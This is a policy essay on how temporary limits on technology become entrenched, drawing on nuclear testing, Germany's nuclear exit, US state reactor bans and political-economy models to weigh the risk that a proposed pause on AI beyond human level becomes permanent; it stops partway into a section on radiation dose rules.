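# When temporary limits on technology become permanent, and what that implies for a cap on AI

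## What it means for a temporary cap to become permanent

In March 2011, days after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, the German government took the country's oldest reactors off the grid for three months while it reviewed the safety of every German reactor. The oldest reactors never restarted, and Germany closed its last three nuclear plants on 15 April 2023, according to *The nuclear phase-out in Germany*, a chronology from BASE, the federal office that oversees nuclear waste.

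Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence propose a similar limit, which would hold AI at roughly the level of a skilled human for some years while people learn how to make stronger systems safe. Supporters defend this as a delay that would postpone any benefits of stronger AI, such as new medicines, but add enough safety to be worth the wait. That defence fails if the cap becomes permanent, because it justifies only postponing the benefits, not giving them up. Matthew Barnett (2023) raised this worry in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, using Germany as one of his examples. He put the chance of an open-ended legal restriction that holds advanced AI back by more than ten years at between 10% and 50%.

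### What a cap on AI would forbid

A cap is a rule that forbids a technology, or forbids developing it beyond a stated level. The cap on AI discussed here would set that level at human-level AI, meaning AI about as capable as skilled people across most intellectual work. It would forbid anyone from building superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

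Regulators need something they can measure, usually the computing power a developer uses to train a model. *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten about a debate on pausing AI, describes the version of a pause that the debaters roughly agreed on. Governments would ban new models above a threshold, such as the computing power used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They would enforce the ban at home by monitoring high-performance chips, and abroad by refusing to export those chips to countries that didn't join and by applying the diplomatic pressure that states already use against the spread of nuclear weapons. A cap at human level would be well above GPT-4 but would work in much the same way.

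Under a cap, people could still legally use existing systems, developers could train smaller ones, and companies could find new uses for both, perhaps under an agency that vets products as the US Food and Drug Administration vets drugs. Society would lose the benefits that only stronger systems could have supplied. Those benefits may be very large or fairly modest, and nobody can observe them while the cap is in force.

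Supporters want the time mainly for research on alignment, meaning whether an AI system reliably pursues what its makers intend. Some also want it for political preparation. They disagree about how long that takes and, more importantly here, about the exit condition, the finding or event that must occur before the cap is lifted. The best-known proposal, an open letter that thousands of people signed in 2023, asked for six months, so it would have ended on a set date. The organisers of the debate could not find anyone to argue for it. Other participants wanted a stop just before dangerous systems arrive. It would last slightly less than the leading country's head start over its nearest rival, so a two-year lead would allow just under two years of research. Others would keep the cap until governments had set up a regulator able to examine new models for signs of danger.

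Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, has called for a moratorium on large training runs that is "indefinite and worldwide", as Barnett points out. He never promised that it would end, so the worry that a temporary cap will become permanent applies only to people who did promise an end.

### Lasting a long time and lasting too long

A moratorium suspends an activity and is presented as temporary when adopted. Many moratoria last longer than announced, but not every one that does is a warning. Entrenchment is the survival of a cap after the reasons people gave for it have lapsed or been satisfied. This can happen within a year if the danger turns out to be imaginary and the rule stays anyway, whereas even a century-old cap is not entrenched if the danger behind it is still there.

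Barnett sorts moratoria into those that governments lift quickly and those that they later write into law as indefinite bans, and his forecast counts years of delay and the lack of an expiry date. Both are measures of how long a ban lasts. They don't distinguish a ban that people keep because it works from one that nobody can get rid of, and only the second kind should trouble a supporter of a temporary cap.

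A temporary cap can stay in place because it is still justified, or because something other than its merits keeps it there. A fairly good way to tell which is to ask whether today's decision-makers, with today's evidence, would adopt the cap if it did not already exist. If they would, its age is no reason to object to it.

The test can be biased towards "yes" in two ways. Today's decision-makers may find the rule natural only because they have spent their careers under it. The rule may also have prevented the experiments that would have shown it to be unnecessary. A "no" is therefore more informative, and a "yes" needs some outside support, such as evidence that the original danger is still real.

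### The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests

The longest-lived cap in Barnett's collection is the ban on nuclear explosions above ground, and it shows why length is a poor guide.

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. The tests spread fallout, radioactive debris that drifts down over large areas and gets into food. The US Atomic Energy Commission denied at the time that the fallout harmed anyone. A study that two American health agencies finished in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

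In August 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and agreed that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric nuclear tests down to one kiloton and most underground tests down to five. A day later, US President Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) proposed to withhold all American tests for one year while negotiators worked on a treaty, provided that the Soviet Union did not resume its own. After that, the United States would renew the suspension one year at a time, and only if it could determine at the start of each year that an inspection system was installed and working and that wider arms control was making satisfactory progress. The suspension would therefore expire unless the United States decided each year to renew it.

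The yearly renewals never began, because the negotiators could not agree on inspections. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) announced that the American commitment would expire on 31 December 1959. He said the country would then be free to test again but would give notice first, and that laboratory work on weapons would continue as it had throughout. Neither superpower resumed testing when the commitment expired. The moratorium lasted in practice from November 1958 to September 1961, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, so the United States refrained from testing for about twenty months after its formal promise had lapsed. The moratorium ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The United States followed within weeks, and the two countries tested more than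 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

Barnett lists the nuclear testing moratorium as one that states later codified into law, but omits that it collapsed first. The *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963) was a new, narrower agreement that bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. It was never presented as temporary. Its text gives it "unlimited duration", with a right to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten a country's supreme interests. The permanent limit was therefore a separate choice, made by governments that had seen the consequences of the moratorium's breakdown.

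Governments would probably choose the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests again. A bomb exploded in the open air still spreads fallout, and in November 2025 a UN General Assembly committee voted 168 to 1, with three abstentions, to call for a broader treaty to enter into force (IPS, 2025). That treaty, from 1996, would ban underground tests as well. Governments that want to ban every test presumably want to ban atmospheric ones, so support for the older rule is probably at least as high. The United States cast the only vote against, but this is weak evidence that it opposes the older rule, because its stated objection was that several paragraphs were inconsistent with its policy or under review.

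The test ban still lacks full support. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) notes that nine of the 44 countries whose ratification the 1996 treaty requires have not ratified it, that Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, and that both Russia and the United States threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. American opinion is also more divided than the UN vote. In YouGov's *Would you support or oppose the U.S. military resuming its testing* (2025), a one-day poll of 3,235 adults, 46% opposed a return to testing, 34% supported it and 19% were undecided. *Americans mostly disapprove of Trump’s nuclear testing plan*, a report by the Russian state agency TASS, adds that 60% of Republicans were in favour. But YouGov asked about nuclear tests in general, and a person can support underground tests while opposing tests that would spread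 fallout over Nevada.

On balance, the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests passes. It has lasted more than sixty years and shows no sign of entrenchment. But it is a limited model for AI, because the ban was easier to keep when the nuclear powers could go on developing weapons through underground tests. These cost more, but Burr and Montford observe that the treaty made them routine. A cap on superintelligence would offer no such alternative to people who want what only superintelligence could provide.

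### Four outcomes

A cap that holds long enough for the question of lifting it to arise can turn out in four ways.

- Lifted on time. Someone meets the exit condition and the authorities end the cap soon afterwards.
- Lifted late. The reasons for the cap disappear, it stays in force for some years more, and then it ends.
- Kept for good reason. The danger persists and decision-makers would adopt the cap again. The atmospheric test ban belongs here.
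- Kept after the reason has gone. The cap stands, decision-makers would not adopt it today, and nobody ends it.

The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing fits none of these, because the Soviet Union broke it while the reasons for it still held. A cap on technology can fail because it is too weak, not only because it lasts too long.

Until a cap is repealed, no one can be sure whether it is permanent or will just be lifted late. It is therefore more useful to measure entrenchment in past cases by how many years the cap remained in force after the reasons for it had gone than to treat it as a yes-or-no question.

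With AI, the harder dispute would be over whether the reason for the cap still applied. People can test whether a monitoring network detects a one-kiloton explosion, but they have no agreed standard for when alignment is solved. After twenty years, two honest people could disagree about whether the same cap still served its purpose. Asking whether they would adopt it afresh would not settle the disagreement, but it would make both argue from current evidence rather than from the fact that the cap already exists.

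### When late becomes never

A forgone benefit is one that people would have had without the cap but never receive, rather than one they receive late. Whether a delay makes a benefit late or forgone depends on who is waiting for it.

In an invented case, a government adopts a cap in year 0, and researchers meet its exit condition in year 10. Five years after developers are allowed to build stronger AI, it leads to a cure for a fatal disease. The first three patients already have the disease when the cap begins.

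| Patient | No cap (cure in year 5) | Lifted on time, year 10 (cure in year 15) | Lifted late, year 30 (cure in year 35) | Never lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would die in year 12 | Cured | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Would die in year 25 | Cured | Cured late | Lost | Lost |
| Would die in year 50 | Cured | Cured late | Cured late | Lost |
| Born in year 40, ill in year 60 | Cured | Cured | Cured | Lost |

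The first patient dies even though the cap ends exactly when it should. The delay was permanent for that person, so a supporter of even a well-run temporary cap has to accept some forgone benefits. The second patient dies entirely because the cap stayed in place for twenty years after the reason for it was gone, which nobody who argued for the original ten years argued for. Comparing the two rows separates the loss caused by the delay from the loss caused by entrenchment. In the last row, the cap never ends, so the loss extends beyond people alive during the delay to everyone who comes after.

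The "no cap" column makes going without a cap look better than it should, because it assumes that the stronger systems do no harm before they produce the cure. Supporters of a cap doubt that assumption, and would say that AI might kill some of those patients before the cure could save them.

People can also lose a benefit within their lifetimes if the ability to produce it disappears. Germany is now dismantling the reactors it shut down, so repealing the law would not bring back a working plant. Skills also disappear, though less visibly, as specialists retire and students choose other fields. Lifting the cap then restores only permission, and rebuilding adds years to the wait. In the invented case, if rebuilding took twenty years after a late lifting, the cure would arrive in year 55, five years after the third patient's death.

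## Why rules outlast the reasons for them

Governments usually have to act to end a rule but can keep it by doing nothing. That cannot fully explain why rules become entrenched, because enough pressure for repeal would make governments act. The usual explanation is that people who benefit from a rule organise to defend it. *Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1995) argues that this is incomplete. Farmers who are organised well enough to keep a subsidy were presumably organised well enough to win it, and would have it today even if no earlier government had granted it. A full explanation has to show how adopting a rule changes later politics in its favour.

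A cap on a technology could outlast the reasons for it in at least four ways. Voters may not know whether they would gain from lifting it. Firms may adapt to it and then pay to keep it. The cap may prevent anyone from finding out whether the technology is safe, and it may drive away the skilled people who would have made lifting it worthwhile. Economists have built formal models of voters' uncertainty and firms' adaptation. This report's arguments about missing evidence and lost skills are less formal and use invented numbers.

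### Voters who cannot tell whether they would gain

Fernandez and Rodrik's *Resistance to Reform* (1991) shows that a majority can vote down a change that would leave most voters better off, even if every voter is rational and knows how many would gain and how many would lose.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in an invented vote on lifting a cap. Lifting it would give 51 of 100 voters $5 each and cost the other 49 voters $1 each, so the voters together would gain $206. Forty-nine of the winners already know that they will win, perhaps because they own shares in the capped industry. The remaining 51 voters know that two of them will win and 49 will lose, but not which two. Each of the 51 therefore expects to gain

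(2 × $5 − 49 × $1) ÷ 51 = −$0.76

and votes no. The cap survives by 51 votes to 49. If the two unknown winners could identify themselves, it would fall by the same margin.

The result also holds with less lopsided odds. In Fernandez and Rodrik's example, 60% of people would gain from a reform and 40% would lose an equal amount each. However, the sector that the reform would hurt employs 60% of people. A third of those workers would gain by moving to the other sector, but none of them knows who. On average they expect to lose, so they vote against the reform even though none of them dislikes risk for its own sake.

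Uncertainty can also help a change to pass. In the paper's second example, 70% of people end up worse off, yet everyone votes yes because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. So uncertainty doesn't consistently favour existing rules in a single vote. The bias towards them appears when people vote again. Voters who adopt a bad reform find out who lost and can reverse it, but if they reject a good one, they learn nothing that would change their next vote, so the mistake tends to last.

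The winners could offer to compensate the losers. In the invented vote, paying each loser a little over $1 would cost the winners about $50 of their $255. But Fernandez and Rodrik point out that the losers may have no reason to believe such a promise, because once the reform is in place the winners are a majority and can vote to stop paying.

Their historical evidence comes from trade policy. In Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, authoritarian governments opened their economies to trade against the wishes of business, and business then became the strongest defender of the new policy. These cases fit the model well but are a weak test of it, because they are the leading examples of reforms that went ahead. They can't show how often voters reject a reform they would have come to like.

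In the model, uncertainty about who will win and lose favours whatever rule is already in place, so it makes a cap harder to adopt and, once the cap is law, harder to repeal. Reforms may also last longer than the model suggests. In a comment on the paper, also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004), Ciccone argues that people move into the activities a reform favours and then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known their own prospects from the start. The same could happen with a cap.

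### Firms that have adapted to the rule

Coate and Morris argue that rules last because firms spend money to take advantage of them and then have more to lose from repeal. In their model, a single firm can switch between two lines of business at a cost, and an official cares about both the public and political contributions.

Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year making pumps, with or without a cap on a certain technology. It could instead make a substitute for that technology and earn $13 million a year with the cap or $6 million without it. Switching in either direction costs $2 million. When the firm sells the substitute under the cap, the public loses $8 million a year, mostly through higher prices. The original reason for the cap has lapsed, and an official is deciding whether to have a cap next year. The official values a dollar of contributions as much as a dollar of national wealth.

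| | Firm still makes pumps | Firm already makes the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's profit with the cap | $11m, after switching | $13m |
| Firm's profit without the cap | $10m | $8m, after switching |
| Most the firm would pay for the cap | $1m | $5m |
| Country's loss from the cap | $7m | $3m |
| Outcome | No cap | Cap |

The official wants a contribution at least as large as the country's loss, which a firm that still makes pumps would never pay. A firm that has already switched to the protected business would pay it, because it has spent $2 million on the switch and would have to spend another $2 million to get out. The country's loss is also smaller after the switch, for the same reason, so the official asks for less.

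The firm would have switched only if there had been a cap in the first year. With that cap, switching earns it $21 million over the two years, net of its payment to the official, compared with $20 million from pumps. Without it, switching earns only $14 million. The cap exists in the second year because it existed in the first, a link that the usual story about interest groups leaves out.

The result holds only under certain conditions. If switching cost nothing, last year's cap would not affect this year's decision. The official must also care about both the public and contributions, because one who cared only about the public would refuse the cap however much the firm gained from it, and one who cared only about contributions would always accept it. The public must be unable to lobby, which Coate and Morris acknowledge their theory depends on and defend on the ground that each citizen loses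 too little to organise. The cap might lapse if there were many firms instead of one, since each might leave the lobbying to the others, or if voters replaced the official with one who cared less about contributions.

Still, researchers could test the model's prediction that rules last longer where people have sunk more money into adapting to them. For a cap on a technology, those people would include makers of substitutes and perhaps the inspectors and consultants who earn a living from compliance. How much they have at stake would vary a lot between caps.

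Fear of entrenchment can do harm even if nothing becomes entrenched. In one version of the model, everybody would gain from a rule that lasted a single period, but the official foresees that it would stay and so never introduces it. A government might reject a useful temporary cap on AI for the same reason, so a credible way to end the cap is valuable to its supporters as well as its critics.

Lifting a cap temporarily might also end it for good. If an outside lender pays a government to suspend a rule for one period, the firm that benefited from the rule moves into other business and no longer finds it worthwhile to pay for its return.

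### Evidence that nobody collects

A cap stops people from using a technology and so from learning whether it is safe. The voters in Fernandez and Rodrik's model are in a similar position, because they learn nothing about a reform they reject. Under a cap, a controlled trial could provide the evidence, but somebody has to authorise it.

Suppose officials think that a capped technology has a 30% chance of being safe. Lifting the cap would be worth 100 to society if the technology is safe and −100 if it is dangerous. They should therefore keep the cap, since lifting it is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 100 = −40 on average. A trial that costs 10 would show whether the technology is safe, and the officials would lift the cap only if it passed. The official who can permit the trial faces a small penalty if it goes badly and gets nothing if it goes well, because the benefits go to other people.

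| Decision and result | Chance | Value to society | Value to the official |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trial, cap stays | Certain | 0 | 0 |
| Trial finds the technology safe, cap ends | 30% | 100 − 10 = 90 | 0 |
| Trial finds the technology dangerous, cap stays | 70% | −10 | −1 |
| Average result of permitting the trial | | **+20** | **−0.7** |

Society should want the trial, but the official has a reason to avoid it. Officials are blamed more for allowing harm than they are praised for allowing benefits, which is enough to deter even those who are neither corrupt nor especially timid. Even if there were no penalty, the official would have no reason to take on the work.

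Without a trial, the estimate stays at 30%. Next year's officials will see the same evidence and correctly keep the cap, and so will their successors. A cap like this would pass the test of whether today's decision-makers would adopt it again, even if the technology had been safe all along. The officials' mistake is failing to run the trial, and they won't notice it if they review only whether to keep the cap.

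But people who want to lift a cap can take this argument too far, because not every trial is worth running. In the example, if the trial wrongly cleared a dangerous technology more than about 29% of the time, society would do better without the trial. Danger from the trial itself can matter even more than inaccuracy, since a 2% chance of causing a disaster with a loss of 1,000 would cancel the trial's whole value. An official who refuses such a trial may be serving the public well, and the lack of evidence is then a consequence of keeping people safe.

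Evidence can also come from places that the cap doesn't cover. If one country forbids a technology and its neighbour allows it, people in the first country can watch what happens in the second. Researchers may also learn something from smaller or weaker versions. A lack of evidence should therefore prolong a cap most when the cap applies everywhere and covers even small experiments. Unfortunately, a cap on a very dangerous technology may need to be that broad to work.

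### Skills and suppliers that leave

As specialists and suppliers leave a capped industry, lifting the cap would bring less benefit each year, so people have less reason to campaign for it.

Suppose that lifting a cap immediately would be worth 100 to the people who might campaign for repeal, that this value falls by 10% each year the cap lasts, and that a successful campaign would cost them 40.

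| Years under the cap | Value of lifting it | Worth a campaign that costs 40? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Yes |
| 5 | 59 | Yes |
| 8 | 43 | Yes |
| 9 | 39 | No |
| 20 | 12 | No |

If researchers proved in year 5 that the danger did not exist, the campaigners would still find repeal worth the effort. If the proof came in year 12, they would not, and the cap would stay even though nobody was defending it. This differs from Coate and Morris's model, in which a rule survives because somebody pays to keep it.

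Firms that campaigned against the cap may also have changed sides. A firm that left the capped industry has built up another business and would have to pay again to switch back. Investors will hesitate too if they think the cap could return. Fernandez and Rodrik show that people may reject a reform they expect to be temporary, even though they would have accepted a permanent one, because they would pay the cost of adjusting up front and benefit only briefly. If a government lifts a cap but might reimpose it, few people may therefore make use of the change.

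The 10% rate is only an assumption, and a cap's real effect on skills depends on what else those skills can be used for. Engineers who can do similar work in a permitted field keep their knowledge up to date. Progress in neighbouring fields can also raise the value of lifting a cap, for example by making components cheaper. Lost capacity is therefore a bigger danger when a cap completely shuts down a specialised industry than when it only stops the industry from advancing.

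### What close referendums show

None of these arguments shows how often rules persist. Counting old laws won't settle the question, because places that adopt a rule usually had more support for it than places that don't, and that support may continue. To address this problem, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, then at Stanford, studied votes that could easily have gone the other way, tracking more than 800 state policies that were the subject of close referendums in the United States since 1900. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) introduced the study to a wider audience. It was his job market paper, which new economists present to possible employers, so it had not yet been published in a journal.

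Freitas-Groff looked at measures that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the share needed to pass, usually half. Electorates that vote 50.5% and 49.5% in favour are much alike, and bad weather could account for the difference. If the measures that narrowly passed are much more likely to be law decades later, the cause is probably that they passed, rather than a difference between the voters. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

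He estimates that passing a referendum makes the policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later. After a century, just under 80% of the measures that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed.

The gap was by definition 100 points just after the vote, so more than half of it had closed. About two-thirds of the narrowing came from defeated measures that later became law, mostly in the first few decades, and the rest came from passed measures that ceased to be law. Narrow defeats were therefore reversed more often than narrow victories. This fits poorly with Fernandez and Rodrik's prediction that voters who reject a change will go on rejecting it, although voters can also learn from other states or change their minds for reasons outside the model.

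The 100-year estimate is less certain than the others because it can only draw on measures that reached the ballot by the early 1920s. In Freitas-Groff's simulations, the effect after a century was about a quarter smaller for measures with more than 55% support, because such measures are more likely to pass eventually if they fail at first.

His explanation for the persistence is simpler than the models above. A referendum draws attention to an issue for a while, then people stop thinking about it, and hardly anyone tries to reverse the result. He found no sign that policies change people's minds or build their own support over time. That is evidence against Coate and Morris's mechanism for ordinary state measures, though the mechanism may still matter for rules that lead firms to make large investments. Persistence was weaker for measures that got more news coverage before the election season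 or directly affected more people, so a cap on a technology that people keep arguing about would probably be easier to reopen than the typical measure in his sample.

### Repeal and stable preferences

Rules do get repealed. Roughly one in five of the measures that narrowly passed was no longer in force after a century, and the governments that opened Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey to trade removed protections that businesses wanted to keep. But Fernandez and Rodrik observe that large trade reforms have almost always come with a change of political regime or an economic crisis, so repealing a rule with strong defenders may take an upheaval that nobody can plan.

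A more basic objection is that rules may last because people still want them. Freitas-Groff's figures are partly consistent with this. Nearly 40% of the narrowly defeated measures were law a century later anyway, so about half of the surviving measures that had narrowly passed would probably have been law even if they had lost the original vote. Stable preferences could explain that half but can't easily explain the rest, because the electorates that narrowly passed measures and those that narrowly rejected them were nearly alike.

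Even so, not all of that remainder is the kind of entrenchment that matters for a temporary cap. These electorates were almost evenly split. If they stayed that way, either outcome would satisfy about half the voters, so leaving the law alone would not go far against what people wanted. The study also counts a rule as persistent whenever it is still in force, even if the danger behind it remains. The estimates do establish that a narrow decision can affect the law for decades after most voters have forgotten it, so people who adopt a cap should not assume that later voters will correct it if it proves to be a mistake.

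It is harder to say how far the figures apply to caps on technology, because the study has too few measures on any one subject to give a separate estimate for such caps. It also does not separate out rules that lawmakers presented as temporary, and a rule with an expiry date lapses unless somebody acts to keep it. The form of the rule may matter too. Freitas-Groff found that proposals that fail in the US Congress often pass later in a weaker form, and he saw a similar pattern for taxes. This suggests that an initial decision matters less when politicians can adjust a policy by degrees. They could adjust a cap set at a threshold in this way, but not a complete ban.

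The study offers even less guidance on international agreements. Freitas-Groff collected referendums from other countries, and they show a similar pattern in a smaller sample over a shorter period. But those were votes within a country, whose government could enforce the result on everyone. An agreement between governments lasts only while each of them chooses to comply, and the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests ended as soon as one government stopped complying.

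## Nuclear power: bans awaiting a condition and rules that kept tightening

Governments have limited nuclear power for half a century, so we can see how the limits turned out. Germany and several American states passed laws against reactors. Most American states did not, but utilities there also almost stopped building reactors because the cost had risen so much. Critics blame much of that rise on safety rules that regulators kept tightening. If they are right, a government can halt a technology by gradually tightening safety rules, without deciding to stop it.

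### Germany's three-month moratorium

Germany first decided to give up nuclear power in 2002, nine years before Fukushima. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens banned new commercial reactors and limited how much more electricity each existing one could generate, based on a working life of about 32 years. The last reactor would have closed in the early 2020s. In 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition kept the ban on new reactors but allowed the existing 17 to run an average of 12 years longer.

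The extension had been law for about three months when the Fukushima accident began. Merkel's government suspended it within days and began the three-month moratorium. The federal Reactor Safety Commission carried out the safety review and reported in May 2011 that German plants were better protected against flooding and loss of power than Fukushima had been, although some of the oldest might not withstand an airliner crash. The commission did not recommend closing the fleet, but that summer parliament passed a law that shut eight reactors at once and set closing dates for the other nine, the last in December 2022. The final three ran until April 2023 only because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had caused a gas shortage.

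Germany followed a three-month suspension with a permanent exit that the safety review had not called for, which is why Barnett and others cite the case. But the exit law returned Germany to almost the same end date it had chosen in 2002. The law shortened the newest reactors' operation by more than a decade compared with the 2010 plan, but its main effect relative to the 2002 law was to close the oldest reactors somewhat sooner.

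The moratorium may still have made the exit easier. The oldest reactors were already off and the power supply had held, so the government could close them permanently without anyone noticing a change. But the accident had also changed voters' minds, and two weeks after the moratorium began, the Greens won the state election in Baden-Württemberg, long a conservative stronghold. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) traces German opposition to nuclear power back to the 1970s and cites a 2015 survey in which 81% of residents supported the phase-out. That opposition probably caused the exit, and the moratorium probably affected its timing. Germany is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that pauses turn into bans by themselves. It does suggest that a pause is risky for a technology that a large, organised movement already wants to abolish.

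By April 2023, however, about six in ten Germans thought the exit was wrong, according to a poll for the broadcaster ARD. If the test of a cap is whether people would adopt it again, the exit passed in 2015 and seems to have failed in 2023. The price of gas had changed over those eight years, while the risk of an accident had stayed about the same.

### What the German exit cost

In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated what Germany lost by closing reactors in 2011. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from German power plants to predict each plant's output from electricity demand, fuel prices, renewable generation and grid limits. They then compared a scenario with the phase-out as it happened to one in which the closed reactors kept running.

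An infographic by Winters, in *The Unintended Consequences*, sets out two such scenarios for 2017.

| Germany in 2017 | With the phase-out | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear output (TWh) | 86.2 | 139.4 | −53.2 |
| Hard coal output (TWh) | 118.3 | 89.8 | +28.5 |
| Lignite output (TWh) | 160.4 | 154.3 | +6.1 |
| Gas output (TWh) | 39.8 | 31.6 | +8.2 |
| Net electricity exports (TWh) | 17.2 | 27.4 | −10.2 |
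| Wholesale price per MWh | $47.3 | $45.5 | +$1.8 |
| Excess deaths a year | 8,550 | 7,407 | +1,143 |

Hard coal replaced over half of the missing nuclear output and accounts for about 900 of the extra deaths. Renewables don't appear in the table because their output is the same in both scenarios. Germany built a lot of wind and solar power in these years, but it could have used that power to replace coal instead of reactors.

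The economists' first version, a 2019 working paper, also estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year and put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, or a little under €11 billion. For the 2022 journal version, they used data up to 2019 and lowered their cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. People still cite the outdated $12 billion figure. In both versions, most of the cost comes from deaths caused by air pollution.

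Closing reactors also removes the risk of an accident, but Jarvis and his co-authors argue that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate that risk to think the exit worthwhile. Suppose a severe accident in Germany would cost €500 billion. To justify an exit that costs €3 billion a year, the closed reactors would have to have had such an accident about once every 170 years if they had stayed open. To justify €8 billion a year, they would have to have had one about every 60 years. Worldwide, two accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have released very large amounts of radiation in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation. At that rate, ten reactors would have one such accident every thousand years. Even if German reactors were twice as dangerous as the world average, the exit would still cost more than it saved by this rough calculation, which leaves out the cost of storing extra waste.

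The estimate measures the deaths caused by giving up nuclear power and is weak evidence of how many the moratorium caused. It assumes the closed reactors would otherwise have kept running after 2011, as the 2010 extension would have allowed. But most of the eight that closed that year had started up in the 1970s and had nearly used up the output the 2002 law allotted them. If the 2002 law is taken as Germany's real policy, the events of 2011 account for only a few years of those deaths.

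Campaigners give larger totals. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) attributes 24,000 premature deaths and 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to the exit by March 2026. That is about 1,600 deaths a year since 2011. The figure covers more closures than the economists' estimate, but it deserves less weight because WePlanet advocates more nuclear power. Both estimates describe forgone benefits in the strict sense, because restarting the reactors now would not help people who have already died from coal smoke.

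### California's wait for a waste site

In 1976 California's legislature barred new reactors until the state's energy commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated way to permanently dispose of high-level nuclear waste. Most of this waste is spent fuel, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years. The condition for lifting the ban is fairly reasonable, but after fifty years nobody has met it.

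The people who want new reactors in California cannot meet the condition themselves. Congress made the federal government responsible for disposing of spent fuel in 1982, and in 1987 it told the Energy Department to consider only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The department applied for a licence in 2008. Nevada's politicians fought the project, and the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010. To satisfy California, Congress would in practice have to pay for a repository, the Energy Department would have to build it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, would have to approve it, and some state would have to accept it. None of these parties loses much if California has no new reactors. Opponents of nuclear power also have a reason to resist every proposed repository, since solving the waste problem would remove their best legal protection against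 new plants.

It isn't obvious that the California law is entrenched, because the country still has nowhere to put its spent fuel permanently. But the reason behind the condition has weakened. When the US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, it accepted California's argument that the concern was economic: without a disposal site, waste might pile up until plants faced huge costs or had to shut. That has not happened, because plants have stored their spent fuel temporarily on site for decades, first in pools and then in steel and concrete casks.

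The drafters tied the cap to one solution, permanent disposal, and the industry found a different way to handle its waste. If they had instead required the outcome they cared about, such as safe waste storage at a predictable cost, the condition might have been met long ago. Drafters of an AI cap could easily make the same mistake, because nobody yet knows which line of safety research will work.

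### How states lifted their bans

California was early to restrict new reactors, but other states did so too. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) counts 14 states that adopted some restriction. The Department of Energy's guide to these laws shows that they differ considerably. Minnesota bans new reactors outright, Massachusetts requires a statewide vote among other conditions, and Rhode Island and Vermont require approval from the legislature. Many of the laws, like California's, restrict new reactors until there is a permanent disposal site for nuclear waste.

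Six states have repealed their restrictions in full: Wisconsin in 2016, Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021, West Virginia in 2022, and Illinois and New Jersey in 2026. The American Nuclear Society's *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026) dates the Illinois repeal to 2026, but the Nuclear Innovation Alliance dates it to 2025. World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear* lists eight states that still have moratoria: California, Hawaii, Maine, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Oregon, Rhode Island and Vermont. Connecticut has partly lifted its ban, and New York's applies only in parts of Long Island.

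No permanent disposal site has opened, and the states that repealed their laws did so because legislators gave up on the condition. New Jersey had required a disposal method approved by the NRC, which the American Nuclear Society's *Gov. Sherrill, PSEG CEO talk N.J. nuclear expansion* calls outdated and impossible to meet. The new law requires only safe storage that complies with the NRC's rules, which existing plants already have. If ending a cap depends on a condition that somebody else must meet, the cap may therefore last until lawmakers stop caring about the condition.

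Illinois moved toward repeal in stages. Governor J.B. Pritzker vetoed a repeal in 2023 and later that year agreed to allow reactors of up to 300 megawatts from 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *US States Continue to Generate Nuclear Legislation* (2025). By August 2025 he supported full repeal. This fits Freitas-Groff's suggestion about policies that politicians can adjust by degrees, since a limit based on reactor size left room for a compromise.

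The Nuclear Innovation Alliance attributes politicians' change of mind to rising electricity demand, the wish to cut carbon emissions and the need for reliable power, all of which made reactors more valuable. New evidence about waste was not the reason. A cap can lose support in this way even if the technology's skills and suppliers are being lost, as long as demand for the product grows faster than the ability to make it declines.

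A review of an old ban can end in support for keeping it. A study in Hawaii concluded in December 2025 that the state should keep its ban, as Canary Media reports. New limits are also being proposed. Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause* describes a New York senator's plan for a new two-year moratorium on nuclear projects, just as the governor raised her nuclear target from one gigawatt to five.

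The effect of these bans is easy to overstate, because something other than state law was stopping construction. None of the four states that repealed their bans by 2022 has since started up a new reactor, and most states that never had a ban have built hardly any since the 1980s.

### Risk at every dose

The usual explanation is the way regulators treat small doses of radiation. High doses are known to cause cancer. For low doses, the NRC relies on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the extra risk is proportional to the dose all the way down to zero, so even the smallest dose carries some risk.

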